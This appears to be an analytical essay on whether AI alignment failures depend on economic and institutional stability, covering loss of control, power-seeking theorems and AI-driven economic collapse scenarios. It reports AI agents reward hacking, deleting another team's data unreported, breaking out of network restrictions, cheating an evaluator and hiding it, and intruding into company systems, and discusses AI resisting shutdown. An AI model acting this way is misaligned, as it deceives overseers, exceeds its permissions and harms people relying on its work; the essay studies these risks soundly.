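# Whether AI alignment failures depend on continued economic and institutional stability

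## What the question asks and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers and users intend. An alignment failure is harm that arises because a system pursues something else. Failures range from an agent cheating on a small job to a system taking lasting control of things people depend on. Most writing about severe failures assumes that people will keep funding, building and running ever more capable systems. This requires investors to keep paying for data centres and research teams, and courts, regulators and power companies to keep working. If the economy or the state broke down, these failures might still happen, perhaps later, or they might not happen at all.

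Alignment failures vary widely in how much they need from the surrounding economy, and cheating by AI agents is near the low end. Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out work with little supervision. The AI safety firm Gray Swan gives them ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of its tests, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse when they assemble software. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. This kind of failure needs an existing model, a computer to run it on and someone with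 a task to hand over, and a stock-market crash would not remove any of these.

For a future AI system to seize control of a national power grid and keep it, someone would first have to train a model able to outwit the people and software monitoring it. Someone would also have to connect it to the grid, or to something from which it could reach the grid. The grid would have to be working, and the system's hardware would have to stay powered while engineers tried to shut it down. An economy supplies all of this, and a severe enough slump might remove some of it.

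An incident from the summer of 2026 falls between these extremes. Agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks bypassed network restrictions, passed messages between runs meant to stay separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the model. The two readings are compatible, and the panel concedes that basic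 cybersecurity practices had lapsed. But if the critics are even partly right, the condition of institutions matters to alignment failures even when the economy and institutions are stable.

### The three risks

Goal misspecification occurs when the objective an AI system is trained or told to pursue differs from what its designers want. The objective is usually a stand-in for something harder to measure. For example, people who set coding tasks want code that works, but they may tell the system that its work will be accepted if it passes the visible tests. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told AI agents this, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's submission. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe a case where feedback during training made AI systems better at convincing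 human evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often.

They distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Either problem can leave a system misaligned, meaning it tends to act against its developers' or users' intentions. Neither requires a powerful system or high stakes.

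Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012. The standard illustration is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Similarly, a system that designs proteins and a system that trades shares would both do better with more computing power. The thesis concerns what a capable planner has reason to do, and researchers have proved versions of it under particular assumptions. Whether a given system acts on that reason depends on its training and on what it has access to. An economy produces many of the means such systems would seek, including chips, electricity and money.

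Loss of control is harder to define, because the several definitions in use give different answers to the question about the economy. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on more than 100 experts, apply the term to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". An example would be a system that copied itself onto servers in several countries, so that stopping it meant taking whole data centres offline. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 2025 edition of that report, which used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and the glossary of the 2026 edition keeps that phrase. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, and others think they could end in human extinction.

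The newer wording brings in cost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification of incidents on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". That difference seems particularly important here because what a society can afford depends on its resources, so the same event could be recoverable at one time and permanent at another. A rich country with competent agencies might be able to shut down and rebuild a large part of its cloud computing, but it might not manage this in the middle of a depression, with unpaid engineers and no spare hardware.

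Other definitions are looser. The UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), requires only that an AI system acts autonomously and that people have no dependable way to steer, limit or shut it off. A short episode could meet that definition, and the OpenAI incident arguably did for a time, but it doesn't meet the stricter one because people stopped the activity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that humans can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. On that account, the systems might not need to be very capable. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that their own control lapses. A passive loss presumably requires years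 of wide adoption, and so an economy that keeps adopting AI.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, sort these events into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. The deleted file in the build cache is at most a deviation, while the captured power grid would be at least bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues placed 12 scenarios from the literature on this scale, using economic impact as a proxy for severity. This proxy is reasonable in a functioning economy but would work less well in a ruined one, where an outage might cost less money, because there was less output to lose, and still hurt people more.

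### What "depend" can mean

The claim that alignment failures depend on stability could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Stability may be needed to build dangerous systems. Takeover-capable AI, meaning AI able to take lasting control from humans if it tried, would have to come out of frontier development, the training of systems more capable than any that exist. That work currently requires enormous sums of money. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale on record. If investors stopped supplying money on this scale, the next generation of models might come late or not at all. This dependence ends once training is done, because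 a trained model is a set of files that survive the bankruptcy of the company that made them.

Stability may also be needed to keep AI systems running. A trained model needs chips, electricity and usually a network, and the largest models need a staffed data centre. This need lasts as long as the system runs, but it takes much less stability to keep an existing data centre powered than to finance ten new ones.

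Finally, stability may turn a failure into a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues name three factors that a loss of control would require: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how important the things the system is connected to are, which channels it can act through, and what permissions it holds. People grant this access largely because it is profitable. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic incentives to put AI into high-stakes settings, and think society will probably end up in a "state of vulnerability", where AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a malfunction in a system whose goals are fine.

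The direction of this last kind of dependence is not obvious. A prosperous society offers a misaligned system more to seize, since its banks, grids and hospitals rely on software. But it also has backup equipment, operators who notice problems, and authorities who can order a shutdown. A society that had lost those defences but kept its automated systems could be worse off than a healthy society or one with no automation left.

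The propensity factor is the hardest to tie to economic and institutional stability. Misaligned goals come from how developers specify objectives and train models, and a cheap training run can go wrong as easily as an expensive one. So someone can consistently think that catastrophe depends on a strong economy but misalignment does not.

### How bad the trouble gets

"Collapse" is used loosely in this debate, for anything from a fall in technology shares to the end of organised government. Three grades of trouble are worth keeping apart:

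- An AI market crash is a sharp, lasting fall in investment in AI companies and their suppliers, with or without a wider recession.
- An economic breakdown is a deep and lasting fall in output, employment or trade across the economy, worse than an ordinary recession.
- An institutional breakdown is the loss of a state's ability to tax, enforce law or keep basic services running.

A collapse in AI investment, a wider economic downturn and the failure of a state can happen separately, or one can cause another. Investors could abandon AI companies while the rest of the economy grew, and a state could fail for political reasons despite good harvests and full employment.

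An argument that is sound for one grade of trouble may fail for another. The argument that AI would halt because nobody could power the data centres is plausible for an institutional breakdown in which the grid goes down. It is plainly wrong for an AI market crash, after which electricity would be as available as before, and possibly cheaper for whoever bought the data centres from their creditors. The argument that governments would rescue frontier development for national security also depends on the grade. A state that can still tax and borrow could do so after a crash, and might manage it in a depression, but not if it could no longer pay its own staff.

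The difference between a crash and a breakdown also matters for reassurance about safety. A crash might give regulators time to catch up with the technology, but only if regulators are still operating. The claim that established models will keep misbehaving through hard times is convincing for a crash, when customers keep using them, but much weaker for a breakdown in which most of the machines have stopped running.

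### "Before" and "instead"

Discussions of this subject often conflate two claims. The first is that economic or institutional breakdown will come before any alignment failure. The second adds that the breakdown will permanently prevent such a failure.

A breakdown could easily come before an alignment failure without preventing it. For example, a depression might stop frontier AI development for ten years. If output then recovered, companies could reopen their laboratories with the old research papers and better chips, and a loss of control could follow a few years later. The depression would only have delayed the failure. For a breakdown to happen instead of an alignment failure, the systems that already existed when it began would have to be too weak to cause the failure on their own, and either the interruption would have to be permanent or people would have to use the time to solve the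 alignment problem.

The chance of "instead" equals the chance of "before" multiplied by the chance that, given a breakdown first, no alignment failure ever follows. With invented figures, if there is a 60% chance that breakdown precedes any loss of control and a 25% chance that it then rules one out for good, the chance of "instead" is 15%. A convincing argument for the 60% alone would therefore leave most of the risk of losing control in place.

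Whether economic collapse would come before an alignment failure also depends on which failure is meant. Small failures have already come first, since AI agents already cheat in a working economy. The order is still open only for severe failures. A severe failure could also cause the breakdown that was supposed to prevent it, for example if a badly misaligned system ran payment or power systems. Barrett and colleagues list economic collapse among the large-scale harms, short of extinction, that a safety analysis of an AI system might aim to prevent.

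### Four views

There are four positions on this question, and a person can hold more than one. The first is that the economy or the state will break down before anyone builds AI that can take control, and that perhaps nobody ever will build it. The second is that alignment failures do not depend on continued stability, because they come from how developers train and use AI, and the systems needed for serious harm either already exist or will exist before any breakdown. The third is that a downturn makes AI safer by slowing the development of more capable systems and leaving more time for safety research and regulation. The fourth is that a downturn makes AI more dangerous, because companies short of money would cut back on safeguards and weakened governments would be less able to stop them.

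## The case that economic breakdown comes first

The view that the economy or the state will fail before anyone builds AI that can take control depends on a chain of five steps:

1. A catastrophic alignment failure needs takeover-capable AI, which does not exist yet.
2. Building it will take more years of frontier development, and so more years of heavy investment.
3. Investment on that scale needs customers who can pay, and banks, courts and governments that work.
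4. Customers, credit or institutions will give way before takeover-capable AI is ready.
5. Frontier development then stops, so the catastrophe comes late or never comes.

People who worry about AI takeover largely accept the first two steps. The third is plausible, although governments might pay where investors would not. Most of the dispute is about the last two. The whole chain is also less likely than any single step. Someone who gave each of the first four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all four together about a 41% chance, and would still have to choose between "late" and "never".

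No prominent writer seems to defend the whole chain. People who expect a breakdown mostly argue for the fourth step, and some of them reject the fifth. They also disagree about the cause. Some expect AI to become so good at human work that wages and demand collapse. Others think investors will eventually want their money back because AI does that work so badly. But AI could also earn enough to repay its investors while displacing workers slowly enough for most of them to find other jobs, so the two arguments together don't show that a breakdown is inevitable.

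### Institutions that fail before superintelligence

In *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a short commentary for the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond argued for a version of the fourth step. He thinks the main risk from AI is social upheaval and possibly state collapse, as thousands of years of economic change happen within months.

His mechanism starts with AI that is better than every human expert, though not yet superhuman. Companies could copy such a system into billions of artificial workers. Hammond then applies the Solow model, a standard account of growth in which doubling both capital and labour doubles output. If anyone can copy labour, capital becomes the bottleneck. In a common textbook version, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling labour alone raises output by about 59%, so each worker produces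 about a fifth less than before. This gives the third step some support, since even an economy with unlimited AI workers would have to wait for someone to finance machines and buildings.

Hammond's weaker claim, that AI can start overwhelming institutions without passing human level, seems more useful here. For example, a court that can hear 1,000 claims a month will stop functioning if AI agents file 100,000, even if each agent is no better than a mediocre paralegal. Employers already have a small version of this problem with job applications, which now take almost no effort to send because of AI. People would also rely on courts and other overwhelmed institutions to manage later, larger risks from AI.

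Hammond expects the upheaval to be well underway by the time anyone develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but he still expects superintelligence to arrive. He adds that if people bungle its invention, it will probably be because they had already bungled the adjustment to weaker systems. On this account, early institutional failure helps cause the later catastrophe, which is nearly the opposite of the fifth step. The institutional breakdown he describes also happens during an enormous boom, so investors have no obvious reason to stop paying.

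Hammond offers no dates or data to show that institutional upheaval would come before superintelligence, and the order depends on how quickly each happens. New technology takes years to affect courts, tax offices and labour markets because people have to adopt it first. If AI took ten years to go from expert level to superintelligence, there would be plenty of time for the upheaval to come first. If AI systems sped up AI research and the gap shrank to a few months, superintelligence could arrive while most institutions were still working much as they do today.

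### A likelier event need not be an earlier one

A former hedge-fund analyst made a similar case from probabilities, in an essay addressed to people who work on AI safety. The analyst ranked mass job displacement as the most likely bad outcome of AI over the next couple of decades, and put the chance that advanced AI causes sustained unemployment of about 20% or more within 20 years at 30% to 50%. The analyst put the chance of a major catastrophe, such as a war involving AI that kills hundreds of thousands or millions of people, at about a tenth of that, or 3% to 5%, and the chance of extinction at about a tenth again, or 0.3% to 0.5%.

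These are personal estimates that aren't based on a model. The 20% refers to "real" unemployment, which includes people who have stopped looking for work or who hold jobs far below their skills. Official figures leave out many of these people, so real unemployment would reach 20% before the official rate did. Job data and formal models of collapsing demand give a better basis for estimating how likely a breakdown is.

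Even if mass unemployment is more likely than an AI catastrophe, it would not necessarily come first. Suppose mass unemployment has a 40% chance of happening within 20 years and an AI catastrophe has a 4% chance. Any catastrophe could still strike in the fifth year, with unemployment peaking in the fifteenth. To conclude that unemployment would come first, one also needs a reason to think that it requires less capable AI than a catastrophe does. The probabilities do not establish this, though it is reasonable to believe.

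The analyst mainly argued that a 50% chance of 50 million deaths in the near term deserves at least as much attention as a 0.5% chance of 5 billion deaths later. The expected number of deaths is 25 million in each case. The estimate of deaths from unemployment is based on research by Harvey Brenner, who told the US Congress in 1979 that each one-percentage-point rise in unemployment was associated with about a 2% rise in mortality. Applying that relationship to a global slump with unemployment above 30% is a long extrapolation.

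The essay also rejects the fifth step. According to the essay, some advanced AI will eventually go bad, and a depression would be the worst time for it, because the government would be weaker and there would be less money for alignment research. Mass unemployment matters in this argument partly because it would leave people less able to survive a later catastrophe.

### A crash because AI disappoints

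The financial version of the argument does not depend on powerful AI. Doctorow (2025), in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, argued that AI companies cannot become profitable. Early internet companies also lost money, but their costs fell with each generation of technology and their finances improved as customers joined. He thinks each generation of AI models costs far more than the last, and each new customer adds to the losses. He expects investors to stop funding the companies when they do not get a return, and considers the resulting crash "already locked in".

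He also thinks the financing is fragile. Some data-centre companies borrow against their graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, but these chips lose value very quickly. The chipmaker Nvidia invests in data-centre companies, which spend the money on Nvidia's chips, so the same money can be recorded as both an investment and revenue. If one company got into difficulty, its suppliers' reported income would therefore fall.

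Doctorow expects harm to workers too, though he does not think AI can do their jobs. On his account, a salesman only has to convince an employer that it can. The employer dismisses the staff, the bubble bursts, and companies switch off the unprofitable large models. By then the former staff have retired or retrained, and nobody is left to do the work. Job losses would therefore depend on what managers believe about AI, so they could happen at almost any level of AI capability. Farah (2026), in *AI doomerism is misplaced*, presented Doctorow's case as a reason to focus on how to pop the bubble instead of on doom.

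Roger McNamee, an early investor in Google and Facebook, made a similar argument in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype* (October 2026). He sees little sign that business customers pay more for AI services than the services cost to provide, and he thinks large language models may be a dead end because they work by probability and will always make errors. He argues that the industry is now so large that its financial problems may undermine the whole economy. He also thinks AI companies talked about existential risk to make their products seem inevitable and to avoid responsibility for the harm they do.

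Their forecasts have not come true so far. More than a year after Doctorow called the crash locked in, investors were still putting in money. McNamee wrote that Anthropic was seeking a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, and that its share sale was a chance for existing investors to cash out. The sale went ahead in November at a lower valuation, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported, but was still the largest on record. Bubbles can last for years, so this doesn't refute either forecast. But neither forecast gives a date, so they provide little help in judging whether economic breakdown would come before an alignment failure.

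The technical premise looks weaker. McNamee lists the break-in at Hugging Face among the industry's offences and suggests that it may have been a felony. The break-in is good evidence of negligence, as he says, but OpenAI's own AI agents carried it out, so it is also an alignment failure and fairly strong evidence that language models can do skilled work.

Neither writer claims that a crash would protect anyone from misaligned AI, since neither thinks the danger is great. Someone who does take the risk seriously cannot simply add the fifth step to the writers' forecast, because a crash is most likely if AI turns out to be weak. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI is equally likely to stall or to keep improving, and that the chance of a crash is 80% if it stalls and 20% if it improves. The overall chance of a crash is then 50%. But nearly all the risk of takeover is in the cases where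 AI improves, and only a fifth of those include a crash, so a crash would remove at most about a fifth of the risk.

McNamee partly answers this by arguing that the industry's past choices have made financial success almost impossible, however good any company's products are. If so, a crash could happen even if AI keeps improving, and it would then matter more for safety. Yet he does not doubt AI's long-term potential and thinks it may one day be transformative. After the crash he describes, someone else could still develop that potential, perhaps by a different technical route.

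### A slump because AI succeeds

CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption and ends in a crash. The investment research firm wrote the essay as a memo from June 2028 looking back on the previous two years, and calls it a scenario, not a prediction. It explores a question from the investor Alap Shah about whether optimism about AI could be right and still be bad news for the economy.

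The story begins in late 2025, when coding agents improve so much that a competent developer can copy the main functions of a business software product in weeks. Customers threaten to replace their suppliers' software this way, and one procurement manager gets a 30% discount from a supplier that had expected to raise its prices. Software companies also charge by the user, so a client that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences. The software companies respond by dismissing their own workers and spending the savings on AI, and other companies with many office workers do the same. Consumers' AI agents also compare prices and cancel unused subscriptions, which wipes out businesses that relied on customers not bothering to do so themselves.

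Demand then falls. In the memo, white-collar workers hold half of US jobs and account for about 75% of discretionary spending, so a 2% drop in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. The effect is slow to appear because well-paid people who lose their jobs can use savings to keep their lives looking normal for two or three quarters. Those who still have jobs start saving more because they fear being next. Some of the unemployed take lower-paid work, which pushes down wages in those jobs. A product manager, for example, goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 driving for Uber. By the second quarter of 2027, the economy is in recession.

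Next, the loans that private lenders made to finance buyouts of software companies start to default. The lenders had assumed that subscription income would continue. Much of their funding comes from household savings held by life insurers, although the lenders had presented it as permanent capital that nobody could withdraw in a panic. When regulators tighten the rules, the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in an increasingly illiquid market. A crash follows in November 2027. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2%, the US stock market is 38% below its peak, and investors are asking whether borrowers with excellent credit can still pay their mortgages. Mortgage delinquencies are rising but remain well below their 2008 levels.

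Many readers took this seriously. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a self-published work of fiction had helped cause that week's fall in share prices. A forum discussion with the same title as the memo, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, recorded falls of 6.6% for the delivery company DoorDash and 7.2% for American Express, against about 1% for the overall market.

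The memo supports the fourth step but counts against the fifth. CitriniResearch expects AI spending to keep rising through the slump, because companies pay for AI out of the wages they save. In its example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI cuts the first to $70 million and raises the second to $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples, while its combined spending on the two falls from $105 million to $90 million. The memo also expects chipmakers to keep reporting record revenues and the largest cloud companies to keep spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres.

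This mechanism has a limit that the memo does not explore. Suppose the company in the example initially had sales of $110 million. After switching to AI, it could lose about 18% of those sales and still cover its costs. A larger fall would make it lose money, and if it went bankrupt it would stop buying AI. Data centre builders also need loans, and in a panic lenders might turn away good borrowers along with bad ones. A deep enough slump could therefore still stop frontier development, but it would have to be deeper than the one in the memo, and AI spending would be among the last to be cut.

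### Falling prices and rising output

Critics first attacked the memo's economics. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that the trading firm Citadel Securities thought the memo ignored basic macroeconomics. Another objection is that compute would be too scarce for so much automation so soon, and its price would rise until many of the uses in the memo were no longer profitable.

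The most detailed reply has two parts, and the first is that the memo counts the losses and leaves out the gains. Customers keep the money that software companies and estate agents no longer collect. The economy in the memo also produces more goods and services than before, so prices should fall and a given wage should buy more. This would not follow if AI cost nearly as much as the labour it replaced. But AI gets cheaper quickly, so a company that replaced $100 of labour with $70 of AI would soon pay $7 and then 70 cents. Customers with spare money and time would also start buying new things, which would create some new jobs.

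Falling prices do not reduce what people owe, however, and the memo's crisis is mostly about debt. If all prices halve, the product manager whose pay falls from $180,000 to $45,000 can still buy what $90,000 used to buy, which is a painful but survivable cut. But her mortgage payment does not change. If it was $45,000 a year, it took a quarter of her old salary and would take all of her new one. Total output can therefore rise while many loans that were sound go bad.

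Critics answer that governments can fix this by creating money and giving it to households. When governments did this during the Covid pandemic, production was falling, and the extra money caused inflation. In the memo, production is rising, so the government could spend heavily without the same inflation and repay the debt later from a larger economy. One participant in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* thought this made the scenario implausible. Another replied that "there is a big difference between 'The Fed Can' and 'The Fed Will'". Even if the authorities had a 95% chance of getting it right, a 5% chance of a collapse in credit would remain.

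That exchange seems to treat the memo fairly, since CitriniResearch had offered it as a warning about an unlikely but damaging outcome. The economic reply shows that a lasting breakdown would require a failure of policy as well as capable AI. The fourth step therefore depends on institutional coherence. A government could probably prevent the worst by taxing the owners of AI and sending out payments, but it might not if it were deadlocked or had lost the ability to collect those taxes.

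### AI that capable could already take control

The second part of the critics' reply is that AI as capable as the memo describes would likely lead to a loss of control, which would make the mortgage market a minor concern. In the memo, AI agents write essentially all code and complete research projects that last many weeks. The best are "substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". The agents also handle people's shopping and payments, and companies have rebuilt their operations around them. Systems like these would speed up AI research, which would produce stronger systems, and they would already have access to much of what a takeover requires.

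Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026) that the two are basically the same issue and are likely to happen together. The usual argument for extinction begins with people building AI that does everything better than humans. That premise also leads directly to mass unemployment, so Grace sees little sense in treating unemployment as realistic and extinction as science fiction.

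AI that could replace nearly all office workers could also do the jobs of security engineers, financiers and AI researchers, which involve most of the skills a takeover would need. This is a serious problem for the argument that displacement would prevent a catastrophe, because that argument assumes the breakdown would happen before takeover-capable AI exists. Halting frontier development at that point would be too late, because the systems causing the breakdown would already be trained and running throughout the economy.

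The objection does not show that a takeover would follow. An AI system also needs a propensity to use its abilities harmfully, and CitriniResearch's agents mostly do what their users want. Developers might have solved alignment by then, in which case their work, rather than the slump, would have prevented a takeover.

The objection does not apply to weaker forms of displacement. The memo's headline figure of 10.2% unemployment is surprisingly low for AI as strong as the memo describes. Much weaker AI might produce a similar figure if it replaced routine work in a few well-paid occupations whose members account for a large share of spending. The objection also does not apply to Doctorow's mistaken dismissals, which require only a gullible employer, or to Hammond's point about institutions, at least where the damage comes from the number of agents rather than their skill. Fear of AI can also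 cause economic damage before the technology does, as it did in February 2026, when share prices fell over events that CitriniResearch had made up.

The fifth step is hard to defend for these milder shocks, though. A recession that began with a few occupations would leave most companies solvent and still looking for ways to save on wages, so they would probably keep buying AI. A disruption large enough to end frontier development through lost demand would seem to require much more capable AI, and then the objection applies again. A financial crash is the main exception, because it would cut off investment without AI first displacing workers. But the research and chips would remain for whoever had money next, so a crash is a much better argument for a delay in development than for a permanent end to it.

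Displacement could also stop frontier development through politics, even if no one goes bankrupt. Some philosophers have proposed using unrest over automation to build a global labour movement strong enough to win an enforceable international ban on frontier research. A ban could last much longer than a slump, so this may be the most plausible way for job losses to stop frontier development permanently. But governments would have to agree on the ban and enforce it for decades, so the institutions in the fourth step would have to survive.

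## The case that alignment failures do not wait on the economy

People who think alignment failures do not depend on stability argue that goal misspecification appears whenever someone gives a system an imperfect measure of success and then optimises hard for it. This mechanism does not involve economic growth, investors or governments, so a crash, a depression or an international ban could stop companies from training more capable AI without changing why trained systems pursue the wrong thing.

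### How a proxy and a goal come apart

Suppose a company wants a working program and uses a set of tests to score candidates out of 100. An AI system writes many candidates, and the company keeps the one with the highest score. An ordinary candidate is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 99, and its score matches how useful it is to users. But one candidate in 1,000 recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, so it scores 100 despite being useless for anything else.

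If the company tries n candidates, the chance that at least one is a cheat is 1 − 0.999^n, and any cheat wins. The averages work out as follows:

| Candidates tried | Chance that a cheat wins | Average test score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 | 49 |
| 10 | 1% | 90 | 89 |
| 100 | 10% | 98 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 100 | 36 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 100 | 0 |

Real value peaks at about 93, when the company tries around 30 candidates. Beyond that, more searching raises the score but makes the product worse. Cheats are as rare in the last row as in the first, but the company has tried enough candidates to find one.

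Money does affect this example. Ten thousand candidates take more compute than 30, so a poorer company might stop near the peak and be better off. Better tests also cost money, and a poorer company might not write them. A downturn could therefore change how far along the curve a company goes, but the curve would still fall after the peak.

The mechanism also works at very small scale. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, using its own scores for its answers as the reward. Across 60 training runs, the model drifted in many directions, including into word salad, and in one case its outputs came to include the claim that its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project, but it shows that a system can learn to exploit a flawed reward without a large laboratory.

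Researchers can often repair a bad objective once they notice it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model to inspect other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for finding a behaviour they had planted. It learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They fixed the reward, without using a larger model, by having a judge compare pairs of inspections and by mixing in harmless models to penalise false alarms. The retrained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms.

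### Why different goals call for the same means

Misspecification explains how a system could end up with the wrong goal, and instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why many wrong goals would be dangerous in the same way. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. As the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains, he relied on John von Neumann's economic theory of rational choice, in which a consistent agent acts as if it were maximising a numerical score. Almost any such score is easier to raise with more resources and hard to raise after a shutdown. Bostrom later took up the idea.

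Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found these arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical, and tried to state them mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, contains the best-known theorems. It defines the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals, if it always made the best choice.

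For example, suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we draw the value of each final state at random between 0 and 1, being off is the best outcome for a quarter of the resulting goals, so a perfect planner would stay on for the other three quarters. Power, the average value of the best state the robot can reach, is 3/4 if it stays on (the average of the largest of three draws) and 1/2 if it is off (the average of a single draw).

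The theorems depend on a kind of symmetry, not on drawing values in this particular way. The options that follow one action must include a relabelled copy of the options that follow the other. Then, if you take any goal and shuffle which final state gets which value, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the action with more options as favour the action with fewer.

The result depends on the structure of the environment as well as on the definition of power, because seeking power can be a detour. The paper gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is not more likely to be optimal.

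An economic breakdown could matter here by removing some of the options that staying on leaves open. With k such options, the share of goals that favour staying on is k/(k+1). If a breakdown removed one of the robot's three options, the share would fall from 3/4 to 2/3. If it removed two, the share would be 1/2, and the robot would have no more general reason to stay on than to switch off. A planner would have less use for staying on in a ruined world with few computers and little power. But the general reason to stay on disappears only when almost no options are left, which is much worse than a depression.

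### From perfect planners to trained models

The theorems assume a finite set of states, an agent that can see which state it is in, and a policy that is optimal for its goal. The results about shutdown also assume that the agent cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present. No trained model meets all of these assumptions.

Imperfect planning is the easiest of these gaps to close. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to policies within a small margin of optimal. In the robot example, a planner that loses at most 0.1 through mistakes would still get at least 0.65 on average from staying on, compared with 0.5 from being off. Staying on remains better on average as long as the loss from mistakes is smaller than the difference in power.

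A more serious criticism is that developers try to train systems that accept being switched off, rather than drawing goals at random. The theorems allow for such goals, though they are a minority of all possible goals. We can learn little from counting goals about what training will produce unless training somewhat resembles a random draw.

It is also doubtful that trained models have goals of the required kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a later argument by Turner himself that a model can reliably take actions that earn reward without any internal idea of reward. Such a model might have many useful habits and no single thing it is trying to maximise. An earlier blog post from Utrecht University, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), raised a related doubt. It objected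 to the idea that for a program that wants to win at chess, humans and resources are things to be fought over. A chess program searches hard for a win, but only among moves on the board.

Proponents reply that companies are training systems to be less like chess programs. These companies reward agents for finishing long tasks in many settings, with access to files, networks and money, and such tasks favour planning ahead. If developers also misspecify the goal, they cannot assume that the resulting goal is among the minority that favour accepting shutdown.

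I think this reply only partly succeeds. It gives a good reason, independent of the state of the economy, to expect the incentive to matter more as systems become better planners. But it does not show that any existing system has a stable goal and acts on the incentive, which only tests can establish.

This limits what the theorems can contribute to the argument about breakdown, and moves most of the weight to experiments.

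### Cheating by current agents

Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Gray Swan's test for it runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Each variant is repeated five times, according to Faisal. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crosses a boundary it should not. Gray Swan has published results for 20 models and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

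Cheating rates range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. It lists open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst. All these companies operate in the same world economy, so the economy can't explain a difference this large. How each developer trains its models is a much more likely explanation.

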